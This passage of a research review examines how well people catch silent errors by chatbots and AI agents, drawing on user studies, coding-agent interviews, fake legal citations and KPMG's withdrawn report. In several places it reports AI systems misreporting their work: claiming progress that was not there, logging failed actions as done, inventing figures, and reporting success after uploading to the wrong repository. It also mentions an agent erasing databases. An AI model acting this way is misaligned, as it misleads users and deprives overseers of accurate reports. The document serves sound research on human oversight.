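*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest look at daily use. It draws on diaries and interviews from 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. People who felt that AI made them more capable barely changed their use after errors, even serious ones. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself.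 She kept using the chatbot. Sal, a medical student, noticed only after a long exchange that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. He told the researchers, "It isn't supposed to be reliable."

Rhonda and Sal may have learned from the errors even though they kept using chatbots every day. Rhonda might now ask to see a draft earlier, and Sal might look up every figure. Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users, so their sample leaves out anyone who gave up on chatbots after a bad error, and the diaries can only record the errors that people found.

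A study of whether people learn which agents to distrust would have to include errors that nobody complained about. Researchers could check a random sample of an agent's reports and record which errors users discovered and how. They would then need to see whether those users checked later reports of the same kind more carefully, and whether they also became suspicious of work the agent does well. The researchers would have to keep following people who stop using the agent.

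The most useful experiment would compare agents that make the same number of visible errors but different numbers of silent ones. If users check both agents equally often, they are learning only from the errors they can see. Another group could receive the correct answer for a random tenth of their reports, which would show whether occasional feedback is enough to teach people which agent to distrust.

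Experience may not be enough to teach people which agents to distrust when the agents are rarely wrong. For a 90% chance of seeing at least one error, a user needs the true answers for 22 reports if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, 114 if it is wrong 2% of the time, and 460 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. To reliably tell an agent that is wrong 2% of the time from one that is wrong 4% of the time, the user would need the true answers for more than 1,100 reports from each. At three reports a day from each agent, that would take over a year, and by then the developers would probably have replaced both models.

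## Do steps, sources and warnings help people catch errors?

The remedies that help people catch errors tend to be modest. When a search tool gave people wrong figures, highlighting the doubtful ones in red roughly doubled the share who made the right choice. Links to sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points. Fuller accounts of an agent's work have helped less. In the most direct test, a redesigned record of the agent's steps seemed to help people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident when they missed one.

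### Reading the agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The agent's trace lists the plan, each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

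In the first study, participants supervised three errands at once. The result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but still trusted the result.

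The failed pizza order shows why a trace can persuade people. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. An agent that mistakes a failed click for a successful one will write the same log as an agent whose clicks all worked, so the log was poor evidence of what was in the cart.

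Bayes' rule shows how poor. Let *r* be the chance that a record looks fine when the work is right, and *w* the chance that it looks fine when the work is wrong. After seeing a record that looks fine, a reader should update the odds that the work is right as follows:

new odds = old odds × *r* ÷ *w*

Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent got her order right. If the agent's log looks fine for 95% of correct orders and 90% of wrong ones, seeing a log that looks fine should raise her estimate only to 81%. If the cart shows the right items for 99% of correct orders and 5% of wrong ones, seeing the right items there should raise her estimate to 99%. A user who trusts the log as much as the cart will be almost certain the order is right when she should be only 81% sure.

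In the second study, participants judged finished runs using three experimental types of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A checklist listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the checklist, and they accepted nearly all the correct answers with each. The checklist took almost nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others. Each type of summary was used for a different set of three tasks, so the checklist's results may be better only because its tasks were easier.

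People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One explained, "I could follow a similar process as it did." Judging the process this way is a sensible check of the agent's plan, but most of the mistakes were in how the agent carried the plan out.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new one. Half the outputs were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the paper's published averages and reproduce them exactly.

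| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs recognised as wrong | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs recognised as correct | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time, all outputs | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports these differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation and corrects for small samples. The time to find an error fell by 0.65, overall accuracy rose by 0.18, and confidence after a missed error rose by 0.85. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from cases where the output was correct. With so few people, even the gain in speed is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes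 zero.

The checklist probably raised confidence because it relied on the agent's own account. The researchers prepared it by hand and gave a requirement a green tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. They could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Redoing it may have hidden some benefit of the new display, but few people would do so at home, because the agent is supposed to save them the work.

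### Taking part in the plan and the work

A user who helps steer an agent might notice more errors than one who reads about its work afterwards. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a plan for each of six simulated errands, then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions, do both or do neither. They earned a small bonus for every good plan and correct result.

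| Share of errands completed correctly | Neither | Correct the actions | Edit the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan, often badly executed) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six errands | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency errand required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the agent could take only one action per step. People who edited the plan could split that step, but those who could only correct the agent's actions couldn't add the missing action, so they all failed. For the trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could correct its actions could override that choice, but more than three quarters still got a wrong result.

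Involving users also did harm in the alarm task. The plan was already perfect, and letting people edit it cut the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked alone. People changed correct work because they had the opportunity, which resembles raising a false alarm about an error. The agent was much weaker than current ones. A better planner would produce more correct plans, so users would have fewer to fix and more that they could make worse.

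Taking part also didn't help people judge when to trust the agent. In every group, participants' trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time and the correctness of the result about 65% of the time. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. One participant admitted to mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine". Taking part increased mental workload too, and people who did both jobs received pay for ten minutes beyond the expected thirty.

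### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight obscure questions, each with two possible answers, with advice from "Theta", a fictional AI.

Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

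| Share of Theta's answers that people accepted | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than correct ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Sources made people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

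Explanations might still give users of a very accurate agent better results on average, even though those users would catch fewer of its errors. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of Theta's answers by 6.5 points when they were right and by 8.7 points when they were wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, the explanation improves results on average once the AI is right more than 57% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, that threshold rises to 93%.

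Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When people opened a source, they spent about 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1. If Theta was wrong, they got the answer right 37% of the time and went along with the wrong answer the other 63%. When they didn't open one, they were right 24% of the time. People who opened a source also rejected fewer correct answers. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may reflect who they were.

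Kim and colleagues also found that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one response said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with a consistent explanation and still accepted 69.7% of those with a contradictory one, even though the evidence against the answer was in the same paragraph. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to doubt anyway.

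An explanation may be more persuasive when people can't check it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

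| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper, showing the full reasoning trace raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support its conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The two-sided arguments had the best result on wrong answers, and the paper describes them as the only display that truly helped people tell right from wrong. But each rate comes from only about 100 judgements, and a seven-point gap between two groups of that size would arise by chance about three times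 in ten.

When people rated a trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 36% of answers and judged correctly 67% of the time. Wrong answers may have come with more confused traces, giving people a good reason to doubt them. If so, a developer who tidies a trace to make it more readable could remove a useful sign of error.

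### Marking the doubtful part

Highlighting can show people where a problem might be, while a trace or a list of sources leaves them to work that out. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) first measured how people did without highlighting. Ninety people chose delivery vehicles by comparing cargo space with length, using either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. On four easy comparisons, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the people with the AI tool took about half as long (1.6 minutes against 3.4).

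In the fifth comparison, the AI tool tended to report a Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for the space with the seats down. Accuracy was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the AI tool. All 27 people who got a wrong answer from the AI tool chose the wrong car, and none of them asked it again. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

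The second experiment had 120 people and used GPT-3, an older model that gives a probability for each piece of text it produces. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw a measurement highlighted in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the red highlights and green ones on the other measurements. On the comparison where the tool made an error, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red highlights and 58% with both colours.

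Highlighting worked because it led people to query again. On the difficult comparison, people made an average of 2.2 queries with plain text, 3.0 with red highlights and 3.6 with both colours, and those who saw highlights took longer to decide. On the easy comparisons, accuracy was about the same in all three groups, so the highlights didn't noticeably lead people to reject good answers, but the two-colour version slowed them down slightly.

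These are the largest gains from any display discussed here, but the experiment's design favoured them. Spatharioti and colleagues supplied the model with the true measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult task. The red highlights therefore tended to fall on real errors, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. In ordinary use, a model can be confidently wrong and may repeat the error when asked again. If the red highlights covered only half of the errors, and people treated the rest like plain text, about 40% would choose correctly instead of 53%. That share could be even lower if people assumed that numbers without red highlights were correct.

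### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also help people check a claim without telling them what to conclude. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence.

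They then ran ten experiments, each with about 72 people, that varied how much of the fact-checker's work people could see. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so they were a hard test of whether its help would mislead people.

Unaided people correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. With the search results and selected quotations, these figures rose to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second increase could easily be chance. When people also saw the reasoning and the verdict, they correctly judged about 86% of the sentences the fact-checker got right, but did significantly worse than unaided people on those it got wrong. Suggested answers had a similar effect on the committees that Shi and colleagues studied.

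The quotations may have helped because the fact-checker's mistakes often came from misreading a relevant passage it had found. A person who sees only the passage can read it correctly, but a person who also sees the fact-checker's reasoning has to notice the mistake and resist the conclusion. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, possibly because people still had to find the important sentence themselves.

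The researchers also used the fact-checker's confidence to decide which sentences people should check. The fact-checker alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. When groups of people judged the 280 doubtful sentences with the quotations and the majority vote was used, this rose to 91.3%. The raters completed about 15 judgements an hour, so five judgements on each doubtful sentence would take around 95 hours, or nearly an hour and a half for each additional sentence judged correctly.

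The benefit also disappeared with practice. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them on the doubtful sentences, and showing them the whole analysis with a verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate. A display that helps new users may therefore hinder experienced ones.

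### General warnings

A warning that AI makes mistakes is easy to add, and many products already carry one. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students then used it for both kinds of task. Those warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check the summaries, but the warning about maths had no significant effect, and few students checked the maths.

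Both warnings named a specific weakness, so being specific wasn't enough. Some students said they already trusted AI with maths, and some said the time limit had kept them from checking. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, said the message "was overridden by competing pressures". Scientific American gives neither the number of students nor the checking rates, so the size of the effect on summaries is unclear. People who check can also still miss an error, as the programmers who ran the wrong tests did.

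Warnings may work better when they arrive at the right moment, as HAT-Lab's interrupting alert did. But such an alert requires a system that can detect the problem, and one that detects it reliably might be able to correct it or stop.

### Why some evidence helps and some persuades

The more useful displays, such as a red number, a quotation or a contradiction, gave people something that could count against the answer and was quick to check. A log of successful steps or a row of green ticks gives people more to read, but it may look much the same whether the agent succeeded or failed. In Bayes' rule, the ratio *r* ÷ *w* is what matters, and more text from the same agent may hardly change it.

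Two results don't fit this account. The redesigned trace in the third Microsoft study pointed to specific evidence, but people didn't find more errors with it. One reason may be that a list of assumptions can include only the choices the system has identified. In the museum errand, an agent that hadn't identified a second meaning of "next Saturday" wouldn't list its reading as an assumption. The full reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 don't fit either, because they were long but didn't make people accept more wrong answers.

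Showing people arguments for and against an answer also gave mixed results. It seemed to help the students with exam problems, but when Jain and colleagues showed people one AI analysis arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate, the accuracy of their judgments didn't change. The students had no other way to check the answers, while the people in Jain's study could search the web. Arguments against an answer may be most useful to people who have no other way to check it.

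Evidence can also be specific and easy to check but still wrong. The sources that Kim and colleagues provided were all real and mostly accurate. A link to the travel site with the wrong museum hours would only reinforce the error, unless the user noticed that it wasn't the museum's own site.

The results fit the selective-checking view's prediction about displays better than the presentation view's. Information helped when it made a check easier or more likely to find the error, but organising information better did little on its own. The acceptance-by-default view explains the errors that remained. About half the people who saw a red highlight on the 4Runner comparison still chose the wrong car.

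The successful displays also come from experiments on answering questions, comparing products and checking sentences. The two sets of experiments with agents that carried out errands found much weaker benefits. None of these studies tested the most obvious equivalent for an agent, showing an independent record of the result next to the user's request. For the museum tickets, that could be the date on the confirmation page beside the words "next Saturday". Only the user knows which Saturday she meant, and she could compare the two in a few seconds.

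## What happens in professional work

Professionals usually know more about their subject than participants in experiments do, and they have more to lose from a mistake. They still treat passed tests as proof that code works, and some have cited court cases that don't exist. It is hard to say how often this happens, because most of the evidence comes from interviews and from errors that became public.

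### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them every day. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- A priori control: before assigning a task, they set limits on the agent, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- Co-planning: they worked out a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces and sometimes wrote the most important lines themselves.
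- Real-time monitoring: they could watch the agent's log and stop it, but they rarely did.
- Post hoc review: they read the finished code, ran tests or asked another model to judge it.

Most experiments on silent errors begin when the agent delivers its work, so they test only how well people review finished work. If developers prevent many errors earlier, by setting limits and planning, those experiments underestimate how well developers protect themselves. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't measure how many errors either practice prevented.

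As the selective-checking view predicts, how closely the developers reviewed code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another, who sometimes needed only a prototype to demonstrate, was happy to let the agent "run wild".

Agents also make review take more work. One developer who wanted a change as small as a font size spent a long time working out code they hadn't written. When a developer asks for a fix, the agent may change other parts too, so the developer has to review everything again. In the checking rule, this extra work increases the time and effort a check takes (*c*). A superficial understanding of the code also lowers the chance that the check finds an error (*d*).

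The developers therefore took shortcuts, and a common one was to treat passed tests as a guarantee. Tests rarely capture everything the designer wanted, and in the programming experiment people missed most of the errors that the tests didn't cover. One developer argued, correctly, that nobody would need to read the code if the tests did capture everything. Others judged the work by the agent's plan or skimmed its summary, which helps only if the plan or summary matches what the agent did. One developer estimated that an agent is wrong about why it did something 10% of the time, and "very confident" even then.

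Developers' checks were weakest when they lacked the expertise to judge the output. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if both agreed, which helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

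Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems plausible, but the interviews don't show how many errors got through, so they can't show whether the shortcuts do more good than harm. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Most of the developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, and longer tasks would leave more to review at the end.

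### Checking published research with and without AI

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps skilled people find errors in other people's work. They assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce some results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further tests of its findings. The organisers already knew of errors in the papers but hadn't made them public.

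Teams were randomly assigned to work without AI, to use ChatGPT however they liked, or to be AI-led. People in the AI-led teams weren't allowed to look at the paper, the code or the data, and had to do everything through ChatGPT. This put them in much the same position as a user who sees only an agent's report.

| | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
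| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Major errors are those that could affect the paper's claims. After adjusting for differences between teams, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than teams without AI (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The differences in minor errors could be due to chance.

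A second measure makes the harm less certain. On average, teams missed 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about. AI-assisted teams missed about 4 percentage points more than teams without AI, but the confidence interval runs from 5 points fewer to 14 points more. The gap is clearer in the count of major errors, which may be because that count probably includes some that the organisers hadn't found themselves. A few strong teams may also account for much of that gap, since teams without AI that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than any other group.

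The experiment doesn't show why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that teams without AI may have tried harder out of professional pride, while AI-assisted teams left part of the responsibility to ChatGPT. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work. Yet AI-assisted teams that reproduced the results took an average of 93 minutes, compared with 82 minutes for teams without AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

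These teams used ChatGPT models from 2024, so the 37% is weak evidence of what current agents can do. The results for people working without AI should stay relevant longer. The paper's estimates imply that teams without AI missed roughly 78% of the known errors, although finding errors was one of their three tasks. An employer who relies on an expert to review an agent's work shouldn't assume that the expert will find most of the errors.

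### Researchers who notice errors and accept them

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers use language models for tasks they had already planned, such as finding or summarising papers. Each participant thought aloud for 30 minutes and then answered questions. Participants weren't told beforehand that the study was about verification.

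They identified seven influences on whether people checked an answer:

- the type of task
- how important verification seemed
- whether a check seemed worth the effort
- how accurate the answer looked
- how far the person trusted the model
- whether the answer seemed relevant
- whether the conversation stayed consistent

Six people noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further. One saw that a summary named GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that can process images, and decided that the error "kind of doesn't matter". The same person did check where the paper's data came from, because that was central to the task. In many experiments, accepting the GPT-4 error would count as overreliance, but it was probably sensible.

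Six people put off checking until they needed the information for their own research, such as a thesis or paper. At least one of them had also accepted an inaccuracy. Waiting saves them from checking material they never use, but they have to remember later which claims they haven't verified. The sessions ended too soon to show whether they remembered.

Some checks failed. One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in an academic format. Another didn't trust the tool but discarded a paper because they believed its incorrect label of the paper as a systematic review. Such an error is especially hard to discover because it leaves no false statement in the finished work.

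A successful check could also lead people to stop checking. One participant looked up a quotation, found that it was essentially correct and didn't check the next two. This is only one person, but alertness seemed to fade after a success in the programming experiment too. Nine of the 16 participants said they didn't trust language models, which again shows how poorly people's stated attitudes predict what they will check.

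### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions, and a language model can invent a decision with a convincing name and citation. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), which takes the figure from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. The database listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts 100 confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom.

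Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people who represented themselves, so the total is weak evidence about lawyers. But some of the lawyers had the training to check and knew the risk. Scientific American describes a lawyer in Alabama who promised to stop citing made-up cases, then cited more at the end of the next sentence. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

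These lawyers ignored a very clear warning. But the cases don't show that such warnings usually fail, because lawyers who learned from their first mistake wouldn't appear in the record a second time.

People may also rely on AI without meaning to use it. In a recent British case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a non-existent decision to the High Court. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

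### From an invented example to a withdrawn report

In October 2025, the consultancy KPMG published a report on customer experience and agentic AI with 45 citations. GPTZero checked each one in *Chasing the Hallucinations* and found that only five accurately point to a real source. Another 28 have paraphrased titles or false details, and 12 are too vague to trace.

Confirming that the sources exist wouldn't have shown whether they supported the report's claims. GPTZero found a likely source for 33 citations and judged that 12 of those sources supported the claim they were cited for, seven partly supported it and 14 didn't. Of the five accurate citations, only one fully supported its claim.

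One case study describes how Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, uses AI agents to analyse energy use in real time. The closest source is a press release about a different company, the Swedish start-up Qurrent, in which Verbund's venture capital unit had invested. The press release doesn't mention AI agents, smart appliances or electric vehicles. Several checks could have stopped the claim:

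| Stage | What probably happened | A check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An AI tool, asked for examples of agentic AI, supplied one that its source didn't support | Ask for the exact passage, and accept "none found" as an answer |
| Writing | The authors used the claim | Open the press release |
| Editing | The citation went through with the wrong title and no web address | Look up a few citations at random |
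| Approval | KPMG published claims about named organisations | Ask each organisation to confirm its case study |
| Local editions | KPMG issued nearly identical versions for individual countries | Ask local staff about companies they know |

KPMG's AI report stayed online for about eight months before GPTZero's automated search flagged it. UBS, the National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London then told the Financial Times that the report's descriptions of their AI use were wrong. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026).

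If five people had checked independently, each with a 50% chance of catching a false claim, only about 3% of false claims would have gone unnoticed. GPTZero estimates that around half of the cited claims were fake or misattributed. The most likely explanation is that few of these checks took place, or that each person assumed someone else had checked.

GPTZero has an interest in the matter, since it sells the tool it used to check the citations. It inferred that AI was involved from the pattern of errors and from its own detector. Its findings about the sources are easier to trust than that inference, because anyone can open the sources and four of the organisations said KPMG's report was wrong about them. An OECD incident record, *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), describes fabricated citations in four reports by another large consultancy.

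### When an agent misreports its own actions

Outsiders can look up a citation, but they usually can't check an agent's account of its actions because they don't have the records. The clearest examples from ordinary work are in the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues analysed, such as the one where the agent uploaded its work to the wrong repository and reported success. A less careful user might have noticed only when a colleague asked where the changes were.

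The developers in these cases all objected, so the cases show that people sometimes catch false reports, but not how often they do. Public incidents tend to involve obvious damage, such as the Replit coding agent's erasure of databases, which Dhanorkar and colleagues mention. An agent that falsely claims to have read every file is much less likely to make the news.

### Why public cases don't give an error rate

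A database of court decisions leaves out the invented cases that lawyers removed before filing and the ones that nobody noticed. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, warns that it doesn't track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. Roughly,

recorded cases = *U* × *e* × *m* × *v*

Here *U* is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, *e* is the share of those filings in which the AI invents a case, *m* is the share of those errors that people miss before filing, and *v* is the share of missed errors that a court discovers and writes about.

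Suppose that the database gains 400 cases in a quarter, that *e* is 2% and that *v* is 50%. If people prepared a million filings with AI, they missed 4% of the invented cases. If they prepared only 100,000, they missed 40%. The database would look the same either way, although people would be checking much better in the first situation.

The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. In mid-2026, Charlotin told Scientific American that the number of new decisions had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter. The database has grown somewhat faster since then, although some additions may be older decisions. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing faster than the number of decisions, lawyers may be catching a larger share of errors, the tools may be making fewer, or courts may have stopped writing about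 every case.

Public cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. An opposing lawyer can show in minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, but a poor argument based on a real case may lose without the client ever learning that AI wrote it.

Testing the tools provides only part of what the formula needs. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Those rates are closer to *e* than to the share of errors that reach a court.

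Searching finished work has a similar limit. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found hallucinated citations in papers that had "survived peer review" at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Scanning every accepted paper would show the share with such errors, but not how many errors authors and reviewers had already removed. To measure how often workers catch an agent's errors, researchers would need a random sample of the agent's reports, a list of the false claims in them, and a record of which claims the workers corrected.

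### Which laboratory findings hold at work

The habit of treating passed tests as proof appears both in the programming experiment and among experienced developers, so it probably isn't just a product of artificial tasks. The number of errors it lets through at work is unknown. Developers and researchers also check more when the result matters more to them, as participants in experiments did when they were paid for correct answers.

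High stakes don't guarantee good judgement, however. Scientific American describes simulated drone missions in which people classified images as civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Their first judgements were mostly accurate, but they reversed most of the ones the robot disagreed with. They seemed to take the task seriously but, unlike a lawyer who can look up a case, they had no independent way to check the robot.

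The evidence on expertise is mixed. Knowledge of a subject often led the 16 researchers to doubt an answer, and more skilled programmers repaired more silent errors. But familiar names and concepts also reassured some of the researchers. The lawyer who chaired an AI subcommittee knew more than most people about AI's failures but still didn't correct his account of the cases.

Other laboratory findings remain largely untested at work. These interviews and incidents don't show whether professionals check less as their agents become more reliable, or how often they reject correct work. They also don't show whether source links, highlighted doubts or warnings like the one in the Boston University experiment would reduce the errors that professionals miss.

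The effect of colleagues is also uncertain. Participants in most experiments decide alone, while a professional's work may pass through several people. A second reader who opens the sources could catch an error the first reader missed, but one who reads only the finished text would see the same plausible case study about Verbund as everyone else.
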